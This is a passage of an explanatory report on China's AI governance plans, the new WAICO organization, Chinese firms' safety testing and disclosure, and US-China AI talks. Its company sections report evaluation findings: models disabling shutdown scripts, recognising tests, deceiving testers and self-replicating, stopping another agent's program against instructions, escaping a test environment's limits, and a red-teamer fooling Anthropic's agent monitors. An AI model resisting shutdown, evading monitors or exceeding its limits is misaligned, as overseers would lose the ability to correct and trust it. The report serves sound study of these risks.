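The grouping is rough, because safety also comes up under other headings. For example, the plan calls for public bodies to regularly evaluate the AI systems they use and for open-source communities to have technical security guidelines. Point 12 proposes platforms on which countries would recognize each other's safety assessments. If Kenya accepted a test done in Shanghai, a Chinese company would not have to repeat it in Nairobi. That would spare a country with few specialists a lot of work and help the Chinese company sell its model.

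Point 10 is the only one devoted to safety. The translator rendered *anquan* as "security", so the drafters' goal appears in English as "a security governance framework with broad consensus". They propose to:

- study AI risks in good time and prepare specific responses
- explore ways of classifying and grading AI systems
- set up a system for testing and assessing risks
- share information about threats and build emergency response mechanisms
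- protect personal information and the data used in training
- spend more on research that makes AI easier to interpret, more transparent and safer
- explore ways of tracing the use of AI services, to prevent misuse
- open a platform for sharing good practice.

Concordia AI found these proposals detailed and took them as strong support for international safety measures. But it could not tell how they would be carried out, since the plan came out under the conference's name rather than the central government's, and no Chinese agency is responsible for implementing it.

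The plan also has no deadlines, no budget and no duties for any particular country. If a model used in 40 countries were found to help criminals break into hospital networks, governments should share information about the threat under point 10. But the plan does not specify whom the first country to notice should call, how quickly, or whether the developer would have to withdraw the model. Diplomats would have to negotiate these details before the emergency mechanism could work.

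Point 10 of the Action Plan doesn't mention weapons or loss of control. TC260 wrote about both seven weeks later in version 2.0 of its Framework, which is addressed mainly to Chinese developers and users. If Beijing discussed catastrophic risks mainly to impress foreigners, one would expect these risks to appear in the Action Plan rather than the Framework. CnAISDA is an exception, since it had used its stronger wording on catastrophe in English.

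One proposal has gone ahead. Point 11 of the Action Plan supports two new UN bodies, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly settled their terms of reference in August 2025, and the Dialogue first met in July 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean. China and the other UN members had agreed on both bodies in the Global Digital Compact before the plan came out.

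### The American plan of the same week

The White House had published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It's unlikely that either government was responding to the other. Trump had ordered the American plan in January and given officials 180 days to produce it, and WAIC takes place every July. Chinese drafters would have known roughly when the American plan was due, but they could hardly have written 13 points and cleared them with several ministries in the three days between the two releases.

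| | American plan | Chinese plan |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Win a race for global dominance in AI | Spread AI's benefits and coordinate its governance |
| Intended readers | US federal agencies, with tasks for each | Governments, companies, researchers and citizens everywhere |
| Safety | Test frontier models for cyber and weapons risks; fund research on interpretability and control; screen orders for synthetic DNA; cut regulation | Grade risks, test systems, share warnings and prepare for emergencies |
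| Open models | Encourage American ones, which could become a world standard | Build open-source communities across borders, with security guidelines |
| Allies | Sell them complete packages of American chips, models and software; press them to match US export controls | No special role for allies; help for developing countries |
| Exports | Enforce chip controls more strictly and close loopholes | Reduce technical barriers |

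The Chinese plan has a more cooperative tone, while the American plan is more specific about catastrophic misuse. The White House told the Commerce Department's AI institute to evaluate frontier models for their usefulness in cyberattacks and in making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it named agencies to do most of the other work. Although the American plan rarely uses the word "safety" and proposes removing rules that slow companies down, it gave the institute a task it could start immediately, whereas no one in Beijing had been told to begin work on point 10.

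Comparing the two plans is somewhat unfair to both governments, because the US government used its plan to direct its own officials, while China's was an offer to other countries. China's domestic equivalent of the American plan is the AI Plus plan, which is also mostly about growth.

The two plans are most similar on open models, because each government hoped the rest of the world would build on its own country's models. The Global AI Governance Action Plan promised a free flow only of "non-sensitive technical resources". This wording allowed for the export controls that Beijing proposed in October 2026, fifteen months after asking other countries to lower their barriers.

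The American plan also included an instruction to counter Chinese influence in international bodies such as the UN and the organizations that write technical standards. Three days later, China proposed a new international body.

### From Li's proposal to the signing

Li announced the proposal in his opening speech at WAIC, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Few details followed. The organization would have its provisional headquarters in Shanghai and aim for cooperation on innovation, wider access and better-coordinated governance. At a meeting with more than 30 countries and international organizations, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu invited governments to help design it. Ma said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter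 Western Dominance*.

An opinion article from the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) recommended starting with uncontroversial work, such as climate modeling, disaster response and farming, rather than with rules. It also presented WAICO as a proposal that accepted geopolitical rivalry and tried to set rules for it.

Xi promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders at the APEC summit in South Korea on 1 November 2025. Preparations were speeding up by the following June, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global traces this to an effort by China and Zambia at UN headquarters in New York to promote "capacity building", the diplomatic term for helping poorer countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions.

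Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). WAIC opened the next day with official representatives of 102 countries and international organizations, according to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026). Most of the governments that attended therefore did not sign the agreement.

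Eight more countries signed in Beijing two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on 31 July. Xinhua reported that the Foreign Ministry counted 38 founding members by 9 November, but did not name the newest.

### What the agreement contains

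According to Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the agreement, WAICO has four purposes: to make human-centered AI available to all, to widen international cooperation, to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI, and to deal collectively with risks while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". It covers only civilian AI, so members' autonomous weapons fall outside its remit.

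Safety is the last of WAICO's four purposes, and none of its six functions is specifically about safety. The functions include matching countries that need AI products with countries that supply them, building skills, encouraging open-source work, and aligning members' development strategies, rules and technical standards. Members could agree on common safety tests as part of their work on standards, but Magliveras describes no duty to test a model, report an accident or admit an inspector.

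The Chinese government has told prospective members not to expect such duties. China Central Television reported in July 2026 that joining will not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development and that members stay free to work with anyone else. The broadcaster listed capacity building, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN as WAICO's three priorities. The technical and ethical guidelines that Ma had put first a year earlier were no longer at the top of the list, although "building policy consensus" could still lead to such guidelines.

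A Council of all members makes the decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council takes geographical balance into account when electing its chair. It can also admit observers, so a country like Britain could attend without joining. Members decide by consensus if they can. Otherwise, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, with at least two-thirds of all members present. Once all 38 have ratified, 26 members would make a quorum, and 18 of them could carry a decision.

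These rules give China no veto. Its influence would come from hosting the Secretariat, being by far the most advanced AI power among the members, and funding. Members pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes and charges the poorest least. WAICO can also accept donations from companies and individuals and earn revenue from joint projects. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund WAICO, which aligns technical standards, if the Council approved and judged that the money would not distort WAICO's work.

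The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras points out a risk in this low threshold, because the organization could start with three members and hold meetings with just two. If other states were slow to join, WAICO would, despite its global name, be little more than a bilateral arrangement.

### Relation to the United Nations

WAICO is an independent organization outside the UN system, although one of its functions is to bring global AI governance into line with the UN's process. In 2023 China backed talks within the UN on an institution to govern AI, but it instead founded a body based in China with mostly friendly members. Chinese officials still call the UN the main channel for AI governance, and China supported the UN's new panel and dialogue, so WAICO is better described as an addition to the UN than a replacement. Magliveras expects WAICO to matter within the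 UN too, arguing that the UN could hardly leave any rules WAICO's members agreed on out of its own discussions.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026), an analysis from a Hungarian university, notes that he did not explicitly endorse the organization. The two accounts are compatible, since Guterres could describe WAICO's origins without recommending it.

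### Who joined and who stayed out

Of the first 37 members listed by SESEC, 16 are from Asia (where it places Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). SESEC quotes a Chinese estimate that the members make up nearly half of the world's land and population, though China alone accounts for 1.4 billion people. Most members have little AI industry.

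The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union did not join WAICO. Hárs thinks the Trump administration opposes almost any AI regulation, and that the EU's own binding law would probably not fit with WAICO's approach. India is the most important developing country outside WAICO. Hárs attributes its absence to Pakistan's membership and India's interest in European-style rules.

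Some of China's neighbors were cautious too. Thailand's prime minister spoke at the conference, but Thailand did not sign, and neither did Singapore or the Philippines. Ten African countries signed at first, which Hárs found surprisingly few given China's investments on the continent.

The United States had organized its own group, signing an AI Opportunity Statement with 35 countries in June 2026. When WAICO's first 29 members signed, Kazakhstan was the only country in both groups, according to a person familiar with the administration's position who was quoted by Reuters and cited in bne IntelliNews' *Xi positions China to challenge US grip on global AI rules* (2026). The outlet interprets the small overlap as a sign that America's partners are reluctant to back WAICO. WAICO's members may also be reluctant to back the American statement, since few of them had signed it. Members are formally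 free to work with anyone, as China says, but most governments had joined at most one of the two groups.

WAICO's appeal among rich countries seems limited compared with that of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. Hárs cites the bank as an earlier case in which China founded its own institution because Western countries would not give up control of the existing ones. Britain, France and Germany joined the bank in 2015 despite American objections, but none of them has joined WAICO.

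### What WAICO has done by December 2026

WAICO has done very little so far because its founding agreement has not yet entered into force. The standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement in a one-sentence decision on 6 November 2026. Three days later, the Foreign Ministry said that China was the first country to ratify it and would push for the organization to begin working. The agreement apparently still needed two more ratifications at that point. Until it enters into force, the Council cannot adopt a budget, a standard or a safety test.

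Besides the 5,000 training places that Xi announced, China has promised to set up AI application centers with regional groups such as the African Union and the Arab League, according to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*. It has also promised to extend its AI weather-warning system to 30 countries. The training offer is modest, at fewer than 40 people per country over five years, or about eight a year, if the places are divided equally among about 130 developing countries. But eight trained officials could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI specialists.

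Other signs of activity are mostly diplomatic. Kazakhstan's president offered to host a regional office. In late October China published a progress report on its AI capacity-building plan, and the Foreign Ministry again invited countries to join WAICO. The commerce ministry has promised to ease technology exports for cooperation among members, which may be a more practical reason to join if the final export catalogue includes that change.

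### Power over the rules, or a voice for those left out

Critics see WAICO as a bid for power over the rules of AI. In the collection published by CEIAS, Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, an organization that defends free expression, calls it part of a strategy to build parallel institutions led by Beijing. He argues that if WAICO trains officials, coordinates research and brings governments together for long enough, China's approach will gradually come to look like normal practice and members will promote it elsewhere, even if WAICO does not replace other forums. In his view, that approach puts state control of information ahead of human rights. He admits that China's leadership in AI governance is still mostly an ambition.

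Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, doubts that WAICO will matter mainly for the rules it writes. It seems to her mostly a way to group projects that China was already running with individual countries. She expects it to give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN and more openings for Chinese AI, and thinks Chinese norms may spread through the models and infrastructure rather than through documents. For example, a health ministry that builds its records system on a Chinese open-weight model would also adopt any refusals and political limits the developer trained into it, until someone retrained the model.

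Defenders reply that earlier arrangements left most of the world out. Kenya, which has since joined WAICO, was the only African member when the network of AI safety institutes first met. Guterres told the Shanghai conference that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Brazil, a democracy with good relations with Europe, joined WAICO to narrow gaps in access, coordinate strategy with other members and do joint research, including on open-source systems. Cambodia's prime minister asked for access to advanced models and computing power.

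Both accounts can be true, because China and the smaller members want different things from the organization. Brazil can gain research partners while China gains support for its positions. The other members' influence will depend on unsettled matters, such as who runs the Secretariat and whether members ever vote down a Chinese proposal. SESEC also leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice.

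Judging by the agreement and the stated priorities, safety is secondary, and the defenders' reply does not answer that charge. Many members may prefer it that way, since a government without reliable data centers has more pressing worries than a model that deceives its testers. But countries that import AI have a strong interest in testing. Zambia, for example, would struggle to find out alone whether a foreign model was safe to use in its hospitals. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to trick into giving harmful answers than comparable Western ones. A shared testing center could check such models for all members. Guterres asked for something similar in Shanghai, urging governments to recognize common standards for testing models, identifying risks and assigning liability.

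## What Chinese companies have done about safety, 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to test their models before release and to publish their safety measures. Outsiders can partly check whether they have, because several organizations now test Chinese models and others count what developers publish. Chinese companies published little about safety in 2025. In 2026, Zhipu delayed the release of a model's weights for safety reasons, Moonshot deliberately weakened a model's hacking ability, and DeepSeek and Tencent had outside specialists test their models.

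### A framework with red and yellow lines

The most detailed Chinese plan for managing frontier risks comes from a state-backed laboratory rather than a company. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Unlike the companies' Commitments, it links test results to decisions. The laboratory's guiding idea is the "AI-45° Law", that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees.

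For each risk, the framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line beyond which the risk is intolerable.

| Zone | Where the model stands | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Below the yellow line | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring |
| Yellow | Between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and control who can use the model |
| Red | Past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

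Testers place a model by considering what it can do, who or what might cause harm, and where it runs. For example, a model that can break into a poorly defended server is more dangerous if anyone can download it than if 50 engineers use it on a closed network.

The laboratory tests models for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, and deception of their users or testers. AI45Lab, the laboratory's safety group, also lists AI research outside human control, self-replication, and collusion among agents as risks. In the first round of tests, in July 2025, no model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that most models had also crossed it for biological and chemical risks. None crossed it for cyberattacks, but that result was soon outdated because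 Chinese models got much better at hacking. The laboratory updated its tests and safeguards in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) attributes the update to rapid AI development.

Alibaba and DeepSeek do not have to use this framework. Among commercial developers, Zhipu seems to have come closest to publishing one of its own. But reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Zhipu's leaders, like those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, spoke openly about existential risk but had not followed up with quantitative safety plans.

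### How little companies publish

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had such results at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

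These figures cover only the testing that companies publish. Companies must test public chatbots for forbidden content, but they give the results to the CAC rather than the public. Some also test privately for frontier risks. Chow's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* cites a person familiar with DeepSeek's work who said the company had run such tests. DeepSeek did not announce the results. The 857 models presumably also include many minor versions, for which a separate safety report might add little.

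Still, seven of the nine companies had signed the Commitments, directly or through a subsidiary, and so had promised to explain each model's capabilities and limitations. A hospital choosing between two models can't use test results that the companies keep private.

Universities do much of the published research. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. No one has published figures on how much money reaches independent researchers.

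### Concordia AI's risk index

Concordia AI began publishing its own measurements in late 2025 on its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform. The first edition covered models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI is a Beijing consultancy that advises AI developers and belongs to TC260's working group on AI safety, so it has reasons to stay on good terms with both the companies whose models it tests and their regulator.

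Concordia AI gives each model two scores for each kind of risk. The capability score comes from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, such as CyBench, a set of hacking puzzles. The safety score comes from tests of whether the model refuses harmful requests, resists jailbreaks (tricks for getting around its safeguards) and answers honestly. Concordia AI combines the two scores into a risk index. A higher capability score raises the index, and a higher safety score lowers it.

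In the year before the first report, the highest index rose by 50 percent for loss of control, 38 percent for biological risks, 31 percent for cyberattacks and 17 percent for chemical risks. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary, reports that the indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax jumped early and then fell for every risk except loss of control, while the biological index of Tencent's Hunyuan climbed steeply. The indices of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, and only these two families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 on a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak.

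In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, but protection against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to refuse questions about nerve gas by showing it many such questions, but it is harder to train a model to stay honest and obedient during a long task that nobody anticipated. Chinese content rules may also have improved the safeguards against misuse, because companies must get their chatbots to refuse forbidden questions before filing the chatbots with regulators, though the rules can't explain the same trend among foreign models.

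The loss-of-control index is also the least direct of the four. It relies partly on MASK, a test of honesty, because a model that misleads people about its actions is harder to supervise. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 on MASK in the first report, and 30 percent scored below 50. However, honesty is an imperfect guide to whether a model would escape or resist a shutdown.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at WAIC on 19 July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Models had become much more capable by then, but the jump may also reflect changes in how the platform measures risk, so it may not be directly comparable with the increases of 17 to 50 percent in the first report.

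### CAICT's tests

CAICT, which drafted the companies' Commitments, also tests their models. It belongs to the industry ministry, whose main job is to promote the industry. It recruits companies for the tests through the AIIA, the industry alliance. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, companies register for the tests, and CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results, mostly without naming the models. Companies that expect to do badly can choose not to register.

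The range of published tests narrowed at first. CAICT's original benchmark, from April 2024, covered tendencies such as an "appeal for power" and an "inclination for anti-humanity", but its early 2025 update reported only on hallucinations, or invented facts. All 15 models tested had hallucination rates above 10 percent, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

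CAICT then ran its tests on 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. The models often wrote attack code on request, and when testers gave them existing code to turn into something malicious, they resisted only 53.7 percent of the time, according to *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT also found a "200% surge", or a tripling, in the harmful content that one unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced under attack. The published summary does not specify whether the comparison is with the same model when not under attack or with earlier models.

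In February 2026 CAICT broadened the benchmark again, adding deception, loss of control, dangerous misuse and the safety of agents. The first results covered agents that run on phones and similar devices. These agents rarely produced harmful text, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe tasks. For example, an assistant might decline to write a threatening message but follow an instruction to send the user's contacts to a stranger. Issue 26 of AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, notes that the tests planned for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, so it was unclear when CAICT would test for the frontier risks it had added.

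### Zhipu delays GLM-5.3

Zhipu's model GLM-5.2 worried security researchers in June 2026 because it made automated hacking cheaper. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the model rivaled leading American models as an agent and cost about half as much to run. In August, Zhipu announced its successor, GLM-5.3, which was even better at finding and exploiting software flaws.

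This time Zhipu delayed publishing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It limited the most sensitive features to vetted security partners and added safeguards against malicious requests. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

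Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel. More than 1,000 were critical or high-severity, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The list supported Zhipu's case that the model would help defenders and was also good advertising.

The delay offers limited protection because GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* attributes all the improvement to longer post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to carry out tasks. Anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so a well-equipped group could try to repeat the extra training. Few criminals have the skill or the chips to do this, but government hackers might.

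Zhipu did take a commercial risk. Its share price had jumped when it made GLM-5.2 open source, and was up nearly 820 percent since the company went public in January, according to the South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source*. While Zhipu waited, rivals with open models had more time to win over developers. But a delay can also bring in revenue, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay the company that made it to use it.

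No published rule required Zhipu to wait, and the company had signed the Seoul pledge, so its own judgment probably played a part in the decision. The commerce ministry had been consulting Zhipu since June about limiting foreign access to advanced models, and the company may also have hoped that a voluntary delay would help persuade officials that companies did not need strict new rules.

### Moonshot weakens Kimi K3.1 Pro

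On 23 October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The released model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33 percent. Concordia AI's headline, "Kimi curbs cyber offense", is therefore true only in comparison with the model Moonshot could have released.

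Removing training data suits open models better than adding refusals, but a model can also learn to hack from ordinary programming, which uses many of the same skills. That is probably why the score fell by less than ten points.

The change appears to have done Moonshot little harm. The company published the weights on 4 November, and a month later Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models on an index of overall progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The change may have put off some security companies that wanted the strongest possible hacking tool.

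The Commitments cannot have prompted the change, because Moonshot never signed them. The export proposal of 16 October, which would ban the export of technology for generating malicious code, probably did not prompt it either, because Moonshot would have had to choose its training data well before that date. Moonshot may have expected such a rule, or it may have acted because Kimi K3 got around the limits of a British test environment in August.

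### DeepSeek pays for a test

DeepSeek's safety work became much more visible in late 2026. It had already published work on reducing reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to get credit for a task without doing it properly. In November, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) came out. DeepSeek had commissioned the evaluation and paid a fee that was agreed in advance and did not depend on the results, and it had no right to review or block the findings.

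Concordia AI tested the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model for cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. It compared the model with the April version and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In all five areas, DeepSeek's model had less dangerous abilities than the strongest models. It could help a user find and exploit a software flaw, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It also beat human baselines on some biology tests, including one on troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

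Safety had improved substantially since April, but much of the protection came from guardrails, which are separate filters around the model. Without them, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40 percent of relevant cases, compared with 12 percent when they were in place. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's defenses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails restored 18 to 47 points. A company that downloads the weights does not get DeepSeek's guardrails and has to build its own.

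Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, had tested a smaller DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, a month earlier. The group took no money or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that, in 34 evaluations, the model did better than earlier versions in several situations, including ones involving blackmail. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of tests. That fell to 2 percent when testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, although testers had told it not to interfere.

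The 39 and 40 percent figures are close, but they come from different models and tests. Both groups found that the models often seemed to recognize when they were being tested, so they could behave better or worse in ordinary use. The 2 percent result suggests that a clear instruction prevents most of this behavior. That helps careful customers, but users who don't foresee the problem won't give the instruction.

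DeepSeek paid a fee and accepted some bad publicity, but it did not delay a release. Concordia AI published its results more than three months after the August version came out. DeepSeek did not comment on the evaluation, so its reasons can only be inferred. It may have wanted to reassure foreign customers. FAR.AI, an American research group, had called the model's safeguards brittle (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*). The Trump administration was also considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models (Maxwell, 2026, *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*). An independent test gives such companies results they can show to worried customers or regulators.

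In November 2026, Tencent went further in one respect by having two safety companies, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model before release, while it could still act on a bad result.

### ByteDance's new department

By August 2026 ByteDance had created an AI data and safety department with the same rank as Douyin, its Chinese video app. The department's head, Wang Yinglei, formerly oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. The department grew out of a data team that ByteDance set up in 2023, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). Most of the work TechNode describes is finding, generating and cleaning data and checking its quality.

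Clean data can make a model safer, and a senior executive may get more attention for safety than a small team could. But ByteDance has not announced that the department can delay or stop a release. The reorganization also has no obvious commercial cost, since better training data would have been worth the effort even without the safety benefit.

Regulation may have influenced the timing. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reports that ByteDance had pulled its Doubao agents a month earlier because of the companion chatbot rules. Those rules had a clearer effect on ByteDance's products than any pledge on frontier risks.

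### Compared with American developers

American developers publish more than Chinese ones about how they manage frontier risks. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management. Outsiders can assess a framework this way only if the company has published it. They can then also notice if the company weakens it, as several American developers have done.

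Part of the difference comes from law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. China has no equivalent requirement. Zhang Linghan, whose group drafted a model AI law, has said Chinese rules on frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming. According to ChinAI, she said the system relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

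Chinese law is stricter in other areas, such as content labels and the filing of chatbots. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 index credits these rules with giving Chinese companies a stronger baseline of accountability on some indicators. Companies outside China are sometimes secretive too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, the American company xAI and France's Mistral all did not respond to the survey for the institute's July 2026 index, according to Axios.

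The two countries differ more in testing before release. The US government's AI institute has agreements with five American developers that cover unreleased models, while Tencent's test of Hy4 is a rare public example from China. American evaluators have also had more access. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how a researcher from the independent evaluator spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehavior. Acting as a rogue model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though the monitors would have caught the plot almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Concordia AI, by contrast, could test DeepSeek's model only from the outside, by sending it requests and studying the answers.

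In tests by the American institute, then called CAISI, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but it seemed to resist jailbreaks and the hijacking of agents better than other Chinese open-weight models. The testers added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however well it does in such tests.

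## Safety talks between Beijing and Washington, 2024 to 2026

The Chinese and American governments are known to have held only two working meetings on AI risks, one in Geneva in May 2024 and one in New York in September 2026. Their presidents have discussed the subject more often, including at three summits in 2026. The leaders wrote down little of what they agreed, and the two governments often describe the same conversation differently.

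### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden administration officials had to push for the first talks. Former White House official Julian Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the idea the "cold shoulder", partly because it resented American export controls. He thinks Chinese officials changed their minds once they saw that other countries expected the two powers to lead and that talking carried little risk for China. The two governments agreed in November 2023 to hold formal talks, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025).

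Chinese and American officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese delegation, and the National Security Council and the State Department led the American one. The Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the NDRC, the CAC and the industry ministry. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American limits on chips. Both governments called the meeting constructive but issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

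Analysts disagree about why the talks went no further. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution in Washington, says the discussion drifted into politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Asia Society analysis faults both delegations, describing them as generalists without technical capacity or authority over frontier models. China did send officials from agencies that regulate AI, but such officials can't necessarily test a model.

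The two governments also wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs, China saw them mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done, while the United States wanted a specialized channel for managing risks. A polite meeting without results would therefore have served China's purpose better than America's.

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the Asia Society analysis still called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The agreement is a political statement with no inspections or penalties. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that each side already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, so the negotiators only had to settle when and how to announce it.

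The statement leaves many risks unaddressed. A commander could make the final decision personally and still start a nuclear war because an AI system had mistaken a satellite launch for a missile. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on more detailed red lines and then bring in Russia, Britain and France, according to the Concordia AI newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

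### The gap, and what Mythos changed

The Geneva channel ended after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Gewirtz says Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials mocked AI safety, so the American side did not want talks. Negotiations over AI turned to chips and computing power. But the two governments had not held a second round in the eight months between Geneva and the inauguration, so the change of president only partly explains why the channel ended.

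Before Mythos appeared, some Chinese experts already wanted to resume talks. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences said at Davos that the two governments should revive their dialogue. The following month in Munich, Fu Ying, the former vice minister who speaks for CnAISDA, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks, but like Zhao, she was not speaking for the government.

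On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model publicly. It gave selected organizations access so they could strengthen their own systems. By July the program included 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the April announcement the turning point for the talks, and Gewirtz says it persuaded the Trump administration that the dangers were already real.

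Chinese officials at first suspected that Mythos was American hype, or a pretext for denying Chinese users access, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Lee writes that they later worried that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and other infrastructure exposed. Matt Sheehan said on ChinaTalk in May that he had heard that some Chinese officials treated Mythos as one more cybersecurity problem, while others seemed shaken and wanted to discuss it.

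If Lee is right, Mythos alarmed Beijing both because of what it could do and because a rival controlled it. China could not get the model, but an agreement on misuse and crisis calls might still make it less dangerous to China.

### Three summits

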